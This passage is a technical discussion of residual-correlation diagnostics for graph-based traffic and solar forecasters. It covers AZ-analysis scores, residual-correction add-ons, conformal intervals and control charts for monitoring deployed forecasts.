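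A correction for the whole network can also be wrong at individual sensors. *Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026) estimated how strongly each residual depends on the previous one at weather stations in South Africa. The coefficient ranged from 0.34 at Winburg to 0.64 at Rhodes, with a mean of 0.46, and the model then used the mean for every station. If each residual depends directly only on the previous one, the correction leaves an autocorrelation of about 0.21 at Rhodes and −0.12 at Winburg, which only a check of each station would find.

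### The correlation score

Zambon and Alippi's *Where and How to Improve Graph-based Spatio-temporal Predictors* (2023; published in *Neurocomputing* in 2026) introduced AZ-analysis, a method for locating correlation in the residuals. AZ-analysis applies the sums behind the AZ-whiteness test to one part of the space-time graph at a time.

The raw statistic can't rank these parts, because it grows with their size. If a part has $m$ edges of equal weight and an average edge sign of $c$, the signs add up to $cm$, which the test divides by $\sqrt m$ to get $c\sqrt m$. With the same average sign, a part with 100 times as many edges has a statistic 10 times as large.

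The correlation score removes this effect by dividing the statistic by its largest possible value, which occurs when every edge sign is +1. The square roots cancel, leaving

$$c_\lambda = \frac{\lambda S_{sp} + (1-\lambda)S_{tm}}{\lambda A_{sp} + (1-\lambda)A_{tm}},$$

where $A_{sp}$ and $A_{tm}$ are the sums of the weights on the region's spatial and temporal edges. The score is therefore a weighted average of the edge signs and always lies between −1 and 1. A score of 0.10 with equal weights means that linked residuals have the same sign 55% of the time.

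The table applies this to spatial edges on the METR-LA test set, assuming equal weights, 1,515 edges at each time step and an average sign of 0.10 everywhere.

| Region | Edges | Statistic | Score | Standard deviation of the score for white residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector with 14 neighbours, one hour | 168 | 1.3 | 0.10 | 0.077 |
| All detectors, one time step | 1,515 | 3.9 | 0.10 | 0.026 |
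| One detector with 14 neighbours, whole test set | 95,900 | 31 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| All detectors, whole test set | 10.4 million | 322 | 0.10 | 0.0003 |

An analyst needs both the score, which measures how strong the correlation is, and the statistic, which shows whether chance could explain it. In the first row, chance could easily explain the correlation. In the last row, even a score of 0.001 would be statistically significant, although a correlation that weak would have almost no practical importance.

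### Scores for a sensor, a time step and a neighbourhood

A sensor score uses all edges that touch one sensor over the whole record, and a time score uses the edges that touch one time step. A local score for one sensor at one time uses the edges within $k$ steps of that residual in the space-time graph, so it covers nearby sensors and times. Depending on $\lambda$, each score uses spatial edges, temporal edges or both.

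In the last worked example, the network of detectors X, Y and Z has a spatial score of $3.5/4.5 = 0.78$. X scores 1 because its residuals agree with those of its neighbour Y every time. Y scores 0.78, and Z scores $0.5/1.5 = 0.33$. By time step, the spatial scores are 0.33 at 08:00 and 1 at both 08:05 and 08:10. The model seems worst at X, but X has only three spatial edges, so it would score 1 in one case out of eight even if the residuals were white.

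A high temporal score at a few sensors suggests that the parameters all sensors share don't suit those sensors. The usual remedy, which helped in the earlier simulation, is to give each sensor a small set of trainable numbers called a node embedding. Cini, Marisca and colleagues (2023) tested this for every sensor in *Taming Local Effects in Graph-based Spatiotemporal Forecasting*. On METR-LA, embeddings reduced the MAE of a graph network with fully shared parameters from 3.35 to 3.07. For the 325 detectors of PEMS-BAY, they increased the number of parameters from about 47,000 to 62,000, whereas separate input and output layers for each detector required 528,000. Training a separate recurrent network for each detector raised the METR-LA error to 3.69.

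METR-LA is a good candidate for per-sensor parameters. *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models* found that METR-LA's detectors differ more in how their readings correlate over time than those in the other five traffic datasets it examined. In the audit's simulation of 50 sensors with known differences, adding parameters for each sensor to a graph model made it the best of the models compared when the sensors differed in how strongly they depended on their own past, but didn't seem to help when they differed in how strongly they depended on one another. So if a sensor's high score comes from its spatial edges, it may be better to look at the graph, its weights and the way the model combines information from neighbours.

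High time scores point to other causes. If they recur at the same hour every day, the model may lack an input such as the time of day. If they start on a certain date and persist, the process has probably changed, and the model needs retraining on recent data. A single burst of high scores could come from an accident, a storm or a fault in the recording system, and local scores help show which sensors were affected.

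Scores can also be strongly negative when errors tend to alternate in sign. Measurement noise is one cause. Suppose the true value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, and the sensor adds measurement noise, both with variance 1. A forecaster that multiplies the last reading by 0.9 carries that reading's noise into the forecast. Its residuals have an autocorrelation of −0.32, or an average temporal sign of about −0.21 if they are Gaussian. Combining several past readings, as a Kalman filter does, fixes this and reduces the error variance by 12% in this example.

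*TEFL* (2026) argues that when readings are noisy, even a predictor that knows the true process leaves errors that are correlated over time. This holds for a predictor that applies the true rule to the last reading, as above, but not for the best squared-error forecast from all past readings, whose one-step errors are uncorrelated over time.

### How large a neighbourhood to use

The analyst has to choose the neighbourhood size $k$ for the local scores. A small neighbourhood gives a precise location but a noisy score, and a large one gives a stable score that mixes the affected region with its surroundings.

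The trade-off is easy to calculate for detectors in a line along a road. Each has two neighbours in space and two in time, and the neighbourhood contains $4k^2$ edges. For white residuals and equal weights, the score's standard deviation is then $1/(2k)$. Suppose a missed dependency gives an average sign of 0.3, but only within five steps of some residual:

| $k$ | Edges | Standard deviation for white residuals | Expected score | Expected score in standard deviations |
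|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 1.5 |

The score stands out most when the neighbourhood matches the affected region. The analyst doesn't know the size of that region in advance, so it makes sense to try several values of $k$. With $k = 1$, a white residual has a score of exactly 1 in one case out of 16, so a map of these scores would have many meaningless peaks. On a denser graph, the number of edges grows much faster with $k$, which makes the scores steadier, but a few steps may cover most of the network.

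### A test with known regions

Zambon and Alippi first tried the method on artificial residuals for 60 sensors over 400 time steps. They made the residuals correlated between sensors in one region of the record and correlated over time in another, overlapping region. They also mixed several types of noise and removed about 20% of the values. The scores located both regions.

If 20% of values are missing at random, $0.8^2$, or 64%, of the edges remain, because each edge needs both of its values. Each sensor then keeps about 255 of its 399 temporal edges, and its temporal score has a standard deviation of 0.06 for white residuals. Only about 38 of the 60 temporal edges between two successive time steps remain, so the score for that pair of steps has a standard deviation of 0.16. In a network this small, the scores can identify a badly modelled sensor more reliably than a badly modelled time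 step.

Zambon and Alippi compared the scores with two classical measures, the autocorrelation of each sensor's residuals and the local form of Moran's I. Autocorrelation can detect only the region correlated over time, and it can identify the sensors but not the period when calculated over all 400 steps. Local Moran's I ignores correlation over time. Unlike the scores, both measures use the size of the residuals, so a few extreme values can dominate the result where the noise has heavy tails.

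The scores' advantage comes partly from how analysts usually apply the older measures. Computing autocorrelations over a moving window would show when the correlation occurs, and averaging local Moran's I over several time steps would make it less noisy, but the analyst would still have two maps on different scales. A residual map like the one in *Spatially-informed transformers* shows where neighbouring errors agree at one moment, but not whether those errors persist.

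### Filled-in readings on METR-LA

In the METR-LA study, Zambon and Alippi trained six kinds of model three times each and calculated scores for all 18. High scores appeared in intervals where the dataset had no real readings and its stored values repeated the last reading before the gap.

Suppose a detector stops reporting at 16:00, when traffic moves at 60 miles per hour, and the file repeats 60 until 17:00. As the rush hour builds, a forecaster that uses the time of day and the neighbouring detectors predicts 55, then 50, then 45. Each residual is positive, so every temporal edge inside the gap has a sign of +1. If a data link failure silenced the neighbours too, their residuals are also positive, and the spatial edges between them also have a sign of +1. The forecasts may still be close to the real speeds, because the residuals only measure how far they are from an outdated reading.

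*Graph Convolutional Networks for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Values* (2022) reports that 8.11% of the raw METR-LA readings are missing, compared with 0.0031% in PEMS-BAY. These gaps can have a large effect on a network-wide test. If 1% of the temporal edges in the METR-LA test set lay inside gaps and all had a sign of +1, the temporal statistic would be about 12 even if all the other residuals were white. The recorded gaps in PEMS-BAY are far too rare to have a visible effect, so the correlation there needs another explanation.

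In this case the analyst should fix the data by marking filled readings as missing, which the AZ-whiteness test allows, and then recalculate the scores. The residuals just after a gap also need care, because a model that uses the last 12 values as input still receives some filled ones for up to an hour after the detector recovers. Its forecasts can go wrong during that period even though the new readings are real. High scores during that period would be a reason to add an input that marks which values are filled in.

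Filling gaps by repeating the last value is still current practice. *Decompose Dynamics Before Learning Dependencies in Spatiotemporal Systems* (2026) compiled hourly measurements of dissolved oxygen from river stations in three American basins. About 47,000 of the 1.88 million entries (2.5%) were missing, and the paper filled them by carrying the last value forward, then filling any remaining gaps backward. All the models in its comparison use the same filled series. Without a record of the gaps, an analyst checking the residuals could not separate the models' mistakes from the effects of the filling.

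### Five sensors with injected correlation

Zambon and Alippi also injected correlation at five METR-LA sensors. The scores identified these sensors, while the MAE barely changed.

A network-wide average would hide a problem of this size. Five sensors are 2.4% of the 207, so even if their errors grew by a fifth, the network's MAE would rise by only 0.5%, or about 0.01 miles per hour for the graph models in the earlier comparison. That is less than half the 0.026 gap between Graph WaveNet and DCRNN on this dataset.

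A sensor's score should be close to zero if its residuals are white. Its MAE is less useful for finding missed dependencies, because errors also differ between roads for legitimate reasons, such as how often traffic jams form. Over the 6,850 steps of the METR-LA test set, the temporal score of a sensor with white residuals has a standard deviation of 0.012. Gaussian residuals with an autocorrelation of 0.2 would have a score of about 0.13, more than ten standard deviations from zero.

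### Solar power at dawn and dusk

The other real network in the study has 487 locations with data on solar irradiance, the power of sunlight per unit of area. Zambon and Alippi scored the one-hour-ahead forecasts and found high values around dawn and dusk.

A likely reason is that irradiance changes fastest at these times, and their exact timing depends on the place and date. If a model predicts sunrise slightly late, its forecasts are too low at many neighbouring locations at once, so the residuals there have the same sign. The sun's position is known years in advance, so adding its height above the horizon as an input should remove these errors. Morning fog could also produce high scores at dawn, but the sun's position wouldn't predict it.

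The average residual at each hour helps to tell these causes apart. If it is clearly positive at dawn over many days, the model has a systematic error that a better input could correct. If it is close to zero but neighbouring sensors still have similar errors on each day, the cause is more likely weather that changes from one morning to the next, which the forecaster may have been unable to predict.

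Scores can be misleading at night. Irradiance is zero after dark, so a model that forecasts 0.3 watts per square metre at every location has a negative residual everywhere. All the edge signs are then +1 and the score is 1, although the errors are tiny. Analysts should therefore exclude dark hours before calculating scores.

### Many scores at once

AZ-analysis of the METR-LA test set produces 207 sensor scores, about 6,850 time scores and 1.4 million local scores, so some will be high by chance. For the sensor scores, a stricter limit easily handles this. Keeping the chance of any false alarm among 207 sensors with white residuals below 5% requires a limit of about 3.7 standard deviations, which is a temporal score of only 0.044 on a record of this length.

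Local scores are harder to handle because adjacent ones share most of their edges. On the line of detectors with $k = 5$, the neighbourhoods of two adjacent residuals share 81 of their 100 edges. A score that is high by chance therefore has high neighbours, and the map shows a patch that looks like a real region, so the size of a patch is not in itself evidence that the region is real.

Local scores are most useful for deciding where to look first. An analyst can select suspicious sensors and hours from the first half of the test record, then check only those on the second half. This works for causes that recur, such as a badly modelled detector or a daily peak. For a single burst, the analyst can only check the raw readings and what happened that day.

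### Scores for longer horizons

Zero is the wrong benchmark for forecasts several steps ahead because even the best forecast can have autocorrelated residuals. In the earlier three-step example, the best forecast's residuals have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.66, which corresponds to a temporal score of about 0.46 if the noise is Gaussian.

Comparing sensors with each other doesn't fully solve this. If another sensor's readings depend less on their past, with a coefficient of 0.3 instead of 0.9, its best three-step forecast has a temporal score of only 0.19. An analyst who took the first sensor's higher score as a sign of a worse model would try to fix a sensor that has nothing wrong with it.

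One solution is to change the edges, since Zambon and Alippi note that the analyst can modify the graph to suit the application. For three-step forecasts, each residual can be linked to the one three steps later. The best forecast's expected temporal score is then zero again for Gaussian errors. But the score's standard deviation is somewhat larger than $1/\sqrt m$, because errors one and two steps apart are still correlated, so the products on neighbouring edges are too.

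## Whether leftover correlation can be turned into better forecasts

Correlation in the residuals is easier to detect than to use for better forecasts. The earlier residual must be available when the forecast is issued, which rules out correlation caused by shocks that hit two sensors at the same moment. The correlation must also persist in new data, and the correction must remove more error than estimating it adds.

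A linear correction removes a share $\rho^2$ of the error variance, but each coefficient fitted by least squares on $n$ readings adds back about $1/n$ of that variance on new data. METR-LA has about 24,000 time steps for training, so a correction that uses the last residual of all 207 detectors adds about 0.9% to each detector's error variance. With only two weeks of training data, it would add about 5%. With the full training set, a correction that uses only a detector's own last residual and those of its seven or so neighbours adds about 0.03%. A correlation of 0.05 with one neighbour would remove 0.25% of the variance, which is enough to justify the smaller correction but not the larger one.

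### Predicting the next error

*Residual Correction in Real-Time Traffic Forecasting* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2022) introduces ResCAL, an add-on that predicts a trained forecaster's next errors without changing the forecaster. Its inputs are recent readings and the errors already known. At 08:00, these include the errors of the five-minute forecast issued at 07:55, the ten-minute forecast issued at 07:50, and so on back to the hour-ahead forecast issued at 07:00. ResCAL then adds the predicted error to the original forecast.

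They first checked that the errors were correlated. They plotted the autocorrelation of five-minute-ahead residuals from DCRNN and from STGCN, a graph network that uses convolutions over time, at one METR-LA detector for each model. Both had high autocorrelation. After the correction, it fell almost to zero at every lag, and the correlations with neighbouring detectors' previous residuals also fell sharply. Since these plots cover only two small groups of detectors, the accuracy scores are better evidence for the whole network.

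The table shows the RMSE of forecasts 15 minutes ahead, in miles per hour, before and after the correction. STAWnet is a network that learns which detectors to attend to.

| Model | METR-LA before | METR-LA after | MSE removed | PEMS-BAY before | PEMS-BAY after | MSE removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STGCN | 5.77 | 5.28 | 16% | 3.75 | 2.87 | 41% |
| DCRNN | 5.53 | 5.32 | 7% | 2.80 | 2.75 | 4% |
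| STAWnet | 5.15 | 5.08 | 3% | 2.75 | 2.72 | 2% |
| Graph WaveNet | 5.10 | 5.09 | 0.4% | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0% |

The correction helps the weakest forecaster most and barely helps the strongest. Even with the correction, STGCN is less accurate than uncorrected Graph WaveNet. So a team with strongly correlated residuals may gain more by switching to a better forecaster than by correcting the one it has.

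The AZ-whiteness test left open whether Graph WaveNet's large spatial statistic on PEMS-BAY came from a missed dependency or from shared shocks. The Graph WaveNet row offers some evidence, because ResCAL receives the neighbours' earlier errors and still found nothing to correct 15 minutes ahead. This suggests that most of the spatial correlation was unusable for point forecasts, although a different add-on might have found more.

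RMSE is the safer measure here because Kim and colleagues trained the original forecasters on squared error and the add-on on absolute error. Some of the improvement in MAE could therefore come from moving the forecast from the mean towards the median, as in the earlier example of a road with occasional jams. For STGCN on METR-LA, MAE fell from 3.33 to 2.98.

Kim and colleagues emphasize the gains in "event situations", which they define as the 20% of time steps where the original forecaster had its largest errors. These steps account for about 63% of the total absolute error of STGCN and DCRNN on METR-LA. For forecasts 15 minutes ahead, the correction reduced the MAE in these situations from 15.29 to 12.77 for STGCN, from 14.53 to 13.46 for DCRNN and from 13.39 to 13.28 for Graph WaveNet.

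This definition favours the corrected forecasts. Suppose two forecasters are equally accurate, with Gaussian errors correlated at 0.9. On the 20% of cases where the first does worst, the second's errors are about 10% smaller on average, and the reverse is true on the second's worst cases. A fair test would define events independently of both forecasters, for example by how fast the measured speed drops.

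It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the past errors. ResCAL uses the same kind of layers as Graph WaveNet and receives the readings as well as the errors, so it could improve STGCN simply by being a second, better forecaster. Kim and colleagues tested STGCN with about as many extra parameters as ResCAL adds, and with an input window twice as long. Both changes made it slightly worse, with MAEs of 3.43 and 3.46. These controls rule out size and window length as simple explanations, but they keep STGCN's architecture, so they don't test whether the gain comes from ResCAL's different layers.

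A more direct control would be to shuffle the past errors in time, leave the readings in order and retrain the add-on. If the gain remained, it could not have come from the order of the errors.

### Errors from last week and from neighbours

A residual from last week may be more useful for correcting a forecast than one from an hour ago. In *Enhancing Deep Traffic Forecasting Models with Dynamic Regression*, Zheng, Choi and Sun (2023) examined Graph WaveNet's residuals on PEMS08, a dataset of traffic counts from 170 Californian detectors. They found weak correlation at lags of an hour and a day but clear correlation at a week, which they attribute to a weekly cycle in travel demand that a model with one hour of input cannot capture.

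Their method collects the errors for all sensors and all 12 steps of the horizon into a table $R_t$ and models it as

$$R_t = A\,R_{t-\Delta}\,B + E_t.$$

The matrix $A$ mixes errors between sensors, $B$ mixes errors between forecast steps, and $E_t$ is the remaining error. The lag $\Delta$ must be at least 12 steps, because at shorter lags some of the errors in the table are not yet known. Two small matrices are also easier to estimate than a full matrix linking every sensor and step to every other. For PEMS08, the full matrix would have about 4.2 million coefficients, while $A$ and $B$ together have about 29,000. Zheng and colleagues train both matrices together with the forecaster.

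On PEMS08, the method reduced Graph WaveNet's one-step MAE from 12.81 to 11.66 and its hour-ahead MAE from 16.74 to 14.76. RMSE fell by less, from 19.95 to 19.45 at one step and from 26.80 to 25.49 at an hour. The method also learns how the remaining errors are correlated at the same moment, but this adds little accuracy. Learning that correlation alone gave a one-step MAE of 12.66, while using last week's errors alone gave 11.79.

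Here the residual check found a dependency that the forecaster had missed, and correcting for it improved a strong model. Adding last week's readings to the forecaster's input might work as well. On PEMSD7, a dataset of speeds, the best lag was an hour, and the same method barely improved Graph WaveNet, lowering its one-step MAE from 1.29 to 1.28. It raised STGCN's hour-ahead MAE from 4.26 to 4.41, although the RMSE improved.

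*Error Adjustment Based on Spatiotemporal Correlation Fusion for Traffic Forecasting* (2025) also trains a correction together with the forecaster, but uses the errors from one step earlier. Its model adds $\Phi\,r_{t-1}$ to the forecast, where $r_{t-1}$ is the vector of those errors for all sensors. A penalty pushes entries of $\Phi$ towards zero for pairs of sensors that the road graph does not link.

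The researchers tested five forecasters on METR-LA and on a Californian dataset of 228 road segments. They report an average improvement of 6.5%, which matches the average reduction in RMSE for forecasts 45 minutes ahead. For forecasts 15 minutes ahead, the average reduction is only about 1.4%.

The results also show that neighbouring sensors help. On the Californian data, Graph WaveNet's 45-minute RMSE was 6.92 without adjustment, 6.90 when each sensor used only its own past errors, and 6.24 when it also used its neighbours' errors. Detectors A and B in the first invented table show the same pattern. Adding errors from two steps back raised the RMSE to 6.49, even though the larger model can represent everything the smaller one can. The researchers suggest that the extra coefficients make training harder.

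However, the final forecast does not contain any past errors. To simplify training, the researchers replaced the original formula with

$$\hat x_t = \Phi\,x_{t-1} + f(x_{t-1} - \Phi\,x_{t-2},\; x_{t-2} - \Phi\,x_{t-3},\; \ldots),$$

where $f$ is the neural network. If $f$ is linear and $\Phi$ is a single number, this is the same as correcting with the last error. For a neural network, it is a different forecaster that takes transformed readings as input. The gains show that this change helped, but they don't measure how much of the original residual correlation was usable.

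### Conditioning on recent residuals

These three corrections change the point forecast, and the researchers judge them by MAE and RMSE, which measure its accuracy. Moghadas and colleagues also try to improve the estimate of joint uncertainty, meaning how large the errors are likely to be and which sensors are likely to err together.

Their model, Teger, treats the errors of all sensors over 12 time steps as one large Gaussian distribution. Its covariance combines a part for time with a part for space, which uses the sensor graph. Once the recent errors $r_p$ are known, the standard formulas for a Gaussian give the mean and covariance of the next errors:

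$$\Sigma_{fp}\Sigma_{pp}^{-1}\,r_p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Sigma_{ff} - \Sigma_{fp}\Sigma_{pp}^{-1}\Sigma_{pf}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{pp}$ is the covariance of the past errors, $\Sigma_{ff}$ is that of the next errors, and $\Sigma_{fp}$ is the covariance between the next and past errors. In the earlier two-sensor example, where the forecaster ignores A, an error of 2 at A makes the formulas raise B's next forecast by 1.2. The formulas also reduce the variance of B's forecast error from 1.36 to 1. The forecaster's weights don't change, so the correction needs no retraining.

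Traffic problems usually spread in one direction along a road, and Teger's structure makes such one-way relations hard to represent. If the weights connecting its hidden factors to the sensors stay the same from one step to the next, the covariance between B's error and A's previous error must equal the covariance between A's error and B's previous error. The weights can vary over time, which relaxes this constraint but doesn't remove it.

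Moghadas and colleagues score the forecasts with a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. If $Z$ and $Z'$ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution and $z$ is the observed value, the score is

$$E|Z - z| - \tfrac12 E|Z - Z'|.$$

The first term of the CRPS penalizes draws that are far from the observed value, and the second offsets part of that penalty when the draws are spread out, so that a forecast whose width reflects real uncertainty isn't penalized too much. For a forecast with no spread, the score is the absolute error. CRPS-sum adds up the values from all the sensors and scores the forecast of the total, so it depends on whether the sensors' errors cancel.

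In the earlier example of 207 detectors with a pairwise correlation of 0.1, a forecaster that assumes independence understates the spread of the total by a factor of 4.6. If the errors are Gaussian, its CRPS-sum is about 23% higher than with the right correlations, even if its forecast for each sensor is perfect.

CRPS-sum also improves when the forecast mean does. For a Gaussian total with a correctly stated spread, the average score is 0.56 times the standard deviation of the error, so reducing that standard deviation by 5% lowers the score by 5%. A lower CRPS-sum is therefore not enough to identify which part of the forecast improved.

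At 60 minutes ahead, conditioning on recent errors improved CRPS-sum by 5.3% to 9.2% on four traffic datasets, averaged over two forecasters. If the whole gain came from a better mean forecast, the error variance of the network total would have fallen by 10% to 18%. A second mechanism, which rescales each sensor's uncertainty by the recent size of its errors, added 0.9% to 4.9%. This second gain comes only from better uncertainty estimates, because rescaling doesn't change the point forecast.

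In 46 of 48 comparisons, the full model scored better than an earlier method that captures correlation over time but does not use the graph. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. With MTGNN, a forecaster that already uses a graph, the two methods' hour-ahead scores on one dataset were 0.0533 and 0.0541, with standard deviations over five runs of 0.0036 and 0.0012.

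Moghadas and colleagues then applied Teger to Chronos and Chronos 2, two pretrained general-purpose forecasting models, without changing their weights. On the Brussels data, 60 minutes ahead, CRPS-sum fell from 0.1798 to 0.1736 for Chronos (3.4%) and from 0.1679 to 0.1649 for Chronos 2 (1.8%). Both gains exceed the variation of about 0.001, but the models still did far worse than forecasters trained on the Brussels data, such as a transformer with Teger, which scored 0.0791.

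The paper describes the frozen models' point forecasts as unchanged, although the conditioning formula shifts the mean. Its tables don't include MAE or RMSE, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from that shift. For Chronos 2, the average single-sensor score improved by 3.7%, from 0.1684 to 0.1621. Correlation between sensors doesn't affect this score, so at least some of the gain came from better means or widths for individual sensors.

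### Intervals that use the neighbours' errors

An analyst can also use the leftover correlation to build prediction intervals without changing the point forecast. *Relational Conformal Prediction for Correlated Time Series* (Cini, Jenkins and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called CoRel. It extends conformal prediction, which builds intervals from a model's past errors on data kept out of training. The simplest version adds the 5th and 95th percentiles of those errors to the forecast to get a 90% interval. CoRel instead trains a graph network to predict these two percentiles from the recent errors of each sensor and its neighbours. It learns from the errors which sensors count as neighbours.

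They measure the quality of the intervals by the Winkler score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty for any reading outside it, proportional to how far outside the reading falls. The table shows scores for 90% intervals, and lower scores are better. GPVAR is a simulated network like the one in the AZ-whiteness experiments.

| Data | Forecaster | Fixed percentiles | Own recent errors | Own and neighbours' errors |
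|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPVAR | Ignores neighbours | 2.14 | 2.04 | 1.67 |
| GPVAR | Uses the graph | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| METR-LA | Ignores neighbours | 40.2 | 33.9 | 25.6 |
| METR-LA | Uses the graph | 36.8 | 30.1 | 26.9 |

On the simulated network, the neighbours' errors help only if the forecaster has missed the dependency. They then recover almost all of the loss, and CoRel's intervals around the worse forecaster are nearly as good as those around the better one. This is possible because the two percentiles that bound the interval can shift together. In the two-sensor example with Gaussian noise, the 90% interval for B's error is ±1.92 if A is ignored, but runs from −0.44 to 2.84 after an error of 2 at A. Its centre has moved up by 1.2, exactly as far as Teger's formula would move the mean. So although CoRel does not change the point forecast, part of what it learns is a correction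 to it.

On METR-LA, most of the gain came from smaller penalties. Adding neighbours' errors to the forecaster that otherwise ignores neighbours narrowed its average interval only from 17.5 to 16.1 miles per hour, but cut the penalty part of the score by about 40%. The neighbours' errors also helped the forecaster that uses the graph, so its residuals still contained usable information. Some of that information may be about the size of the next error and not its direction, and a correction to the mean could not use it.

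CoRel's intervals don't always reach their stated coverage. On electricity meters, its 90% intervals contained only 85% to 87% of readings, depending on the forecaster. The calibration data covered less than a year, so the errors probably changed with the seasons. Updating a few parameters per meter during the test period raised coverage by one to two percentage points. Cini and colleagues suggest using tests for correlated residuals, including the AZ-whiteness test, to decide whether CoRel is worth using.

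### Gains that are too large, and a correction that failed

Biswas, Elahi and colleagues (2026), in *One Step Closer to Ground Truth*, report much larger gains than any of these studies. They train one transformer to forecast a series and a second to forecast the first one's errors. To avoid overcorrecting, they multiply the predicted errors by 0.05 before subtracting them. For forecasts 96 steps ahead on a traffic benchmark, they report that the MSE fell 68%, from 0.395 to 0.126.

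The described correction can't produce this gain. Even if the second model predicted every error exactly, subtracting 5% of each would leave 95%, and the MSE would fall by only about 10%. A second model whose predictions were some 20 times too large could reduce the MSE further at this weight, but its MSE at full weight would then be far higher than the 0.295 that Biswas and colleagues report. The results on a weather benchmark are also odd, because the corrected MSE is about 0.026 at both 96 and 720 steps ahead, while the original forecaster's rises from 0.174 to 0.358. Something other than the order of the residuals probably explains most of the improvement.

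Shuffling the residuals would not show whether the gain comes from a real pattern in their order or from accidentally giving the model information from the test period, because the gain would disappear in both cases.

Lian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result in finance. *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification* forecasts volatility, the size of price swings, for five American shares and funds. Their first model is a linear regression on the latest value and the averages of the last three and six values. Its errors had 74% less variance than the series and a lag-one autocorrelation of only −0.02. They trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next error from past errors alone. This correction raised the average MSE from 0.305 to 0.359 and made the forecasts worse for all five assets. The same kind of network trained directly on the volatility series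 had an MSE of 0.265.

Lian and colleagues conclude that a simpler residual series is not necessarily easier to learn from, but their residuals were not white. The autocorrelation at lag six was −0.37, and it was similar for every asset. They do not settle on one cause, but their volatility measure is a likely one. Each value covers the last six price changes, so a large change raises the measure for six observations and then drops out. A forecaster that did not predict the large change is likely to forecast too high when that change leaves the window.

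By the $\rho^2$ rule, subtracting 0.37 times the error from six steps earlier should reduce the MSE by about 14%, to 0.263, which would almost match the MSE of the network trained on the original series. The correlation therefore seems to have been usable, but the neural correction failed to use it. The version that Lian and colleagues selected took only the previous five steps as input, which excluded the error at lag six. Versions that took 10 and 20 steps included it, but had even higher errors.

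## Watching a forecaster in operation

A forecaster can do well on test data and fail later because a sensor slips out of calibration, a new junction opens or drivers change their habits. Engineers therefore repeat the residual checks as new readings arrive. But if one sensor had 24 independent tests a day at the 5% level, at least one would give a false alarm on about 70% of days.

Monitoring rules are usually judged by their average run length, the expected number of checks before an alarm. It should be long when there is no fault and short after one occurs. If the checks are independent and each has a false alarm probability $\alpha$, the average run length without a fault is $1/\alpha$, which is 20 checks at the 5% level.

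### Control charts on residuals

Control charts come from manufacturing, and the standard ones assume that successive measurements are independent. To handle dependent measurements, Alwan and Roberts (1988) proposed fitting a time series model and charting its residuals, which are white noise if the model is right. *Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes* (Tang, 2011) describes this method and the charts engineers use with it. In the formulas below, $r_t$ is the residual divided by its normal standard deviation, $\sigma$.

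- A Shewhart chart, also called an individuals chart, raises an alarm if $|r_t| > L$. The usual limit is $L = 3$.
- An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart tracks $W_t = (1-\lambda)W_{t-1} + \lambda r_t$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if $|W_t| > h$. For white residuals, the standard deviation of $W_t$ settles at $\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$, which is 0.23 for $\lambda = 0.1$.
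- A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart tracks $C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + r_t - k)$ and raises an alarm if $C_t > h$. A second sum does the same for negative residuals. The best $k$ is half the shift that the engineer wants to detect.

The table gives average run lengths for a sustained shift in the mean of Gaussian white residuals. The EWMA figures are Tang's, for $\lambda = 0.1$ and limits of ±0.628. The CUSUM chart has $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

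| Lasting shift in the mean residual | Shewhart | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 400 | 465 |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 155 | 29 | 38 |
| $1\sigma$ | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| $3\sigma$ | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The Shewhart chart uses only the latest residual, so it detects large jumps quickly but small ones slowly. The other two charts combine evidence from many residuals.

All three charts, as defined here, detect a change in the average residual. To detect new autocorrelation, an engineer can chart the product of each residual and the one before it. To detect a missed link between two sensors, the engineer can chart the product of one sensor's residual and the other's previous residual.

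### False alarms across a network

With readings every five minutes, a run length of 370 checks is about 31 hours. On a network of 207 detectors, three-sigma Shewhart charts would raise about 161 false alarms a day. Widening the limits to five sigma would reduce the rate to about one a month if the residuals were Gaussian.

Traffic residuals are not Gaussian. The five-sigma limits would still give about 390 false alarms a day in the earlier example of long traffic jams. Dividing each residual by the spread expected under current conditions matters more here than the choice of limit.

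Running a correlation test on each of 207 sensors every hour takes 4,968 tests a day, and at the 5% level about 248 of them would give false alarms. To get only one a month, the level has to be about 1 in 149,000, or 0.000007.

The stricter level makes real problems slower to find. Suppose a correlation of 0.1 appears between the residuals of one pair of sensors, and the test uses the signs of their products, as the AZ-whiteness test does. The average sign is then 0.064. For 80% power, the number of readings needed is

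$$n = \left(\frac{z + 0.84}{0.064}\right)^2,$$

where $z$ is the critical value, 1.96 at the 5% level and 4.50 at the stricter one. With five-minute readings, the test needs about 7 days at the 5% level and 24 days at the stricter level. An ordinary correlation test on Gaussian residuals would need about 10 days at the stricter level.

Adding up the signs from several neighbouring pairs can shorten this. If $k$ of $m$ pooled pairs have the new correlation, the time needed changes by a factor of $m/k^2$:

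| Pairs in the test | Pairs with the new correlation | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 244 |

Pooling therefore helps only if more than about $\sqrt m$ of the pairs are affected.

Testing less often also helps slightly. Daily tests would allow a significance level 24 times higher and would find the correlation on a single pair in about 18 days.

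An hourly test that looks back over 24 days shares almost all its data with the test an hour earlier, so its false alarms come in long runs. The 248 a day are individual test rejections, and there are fewer separate incidents. A CUSUM chart on the signs avoids choosing a window. If it is tuned to a correlation of 0.1 and also limited to one false alarm a month across the network, a standard approximation gives an average detection delay of about 13 days.

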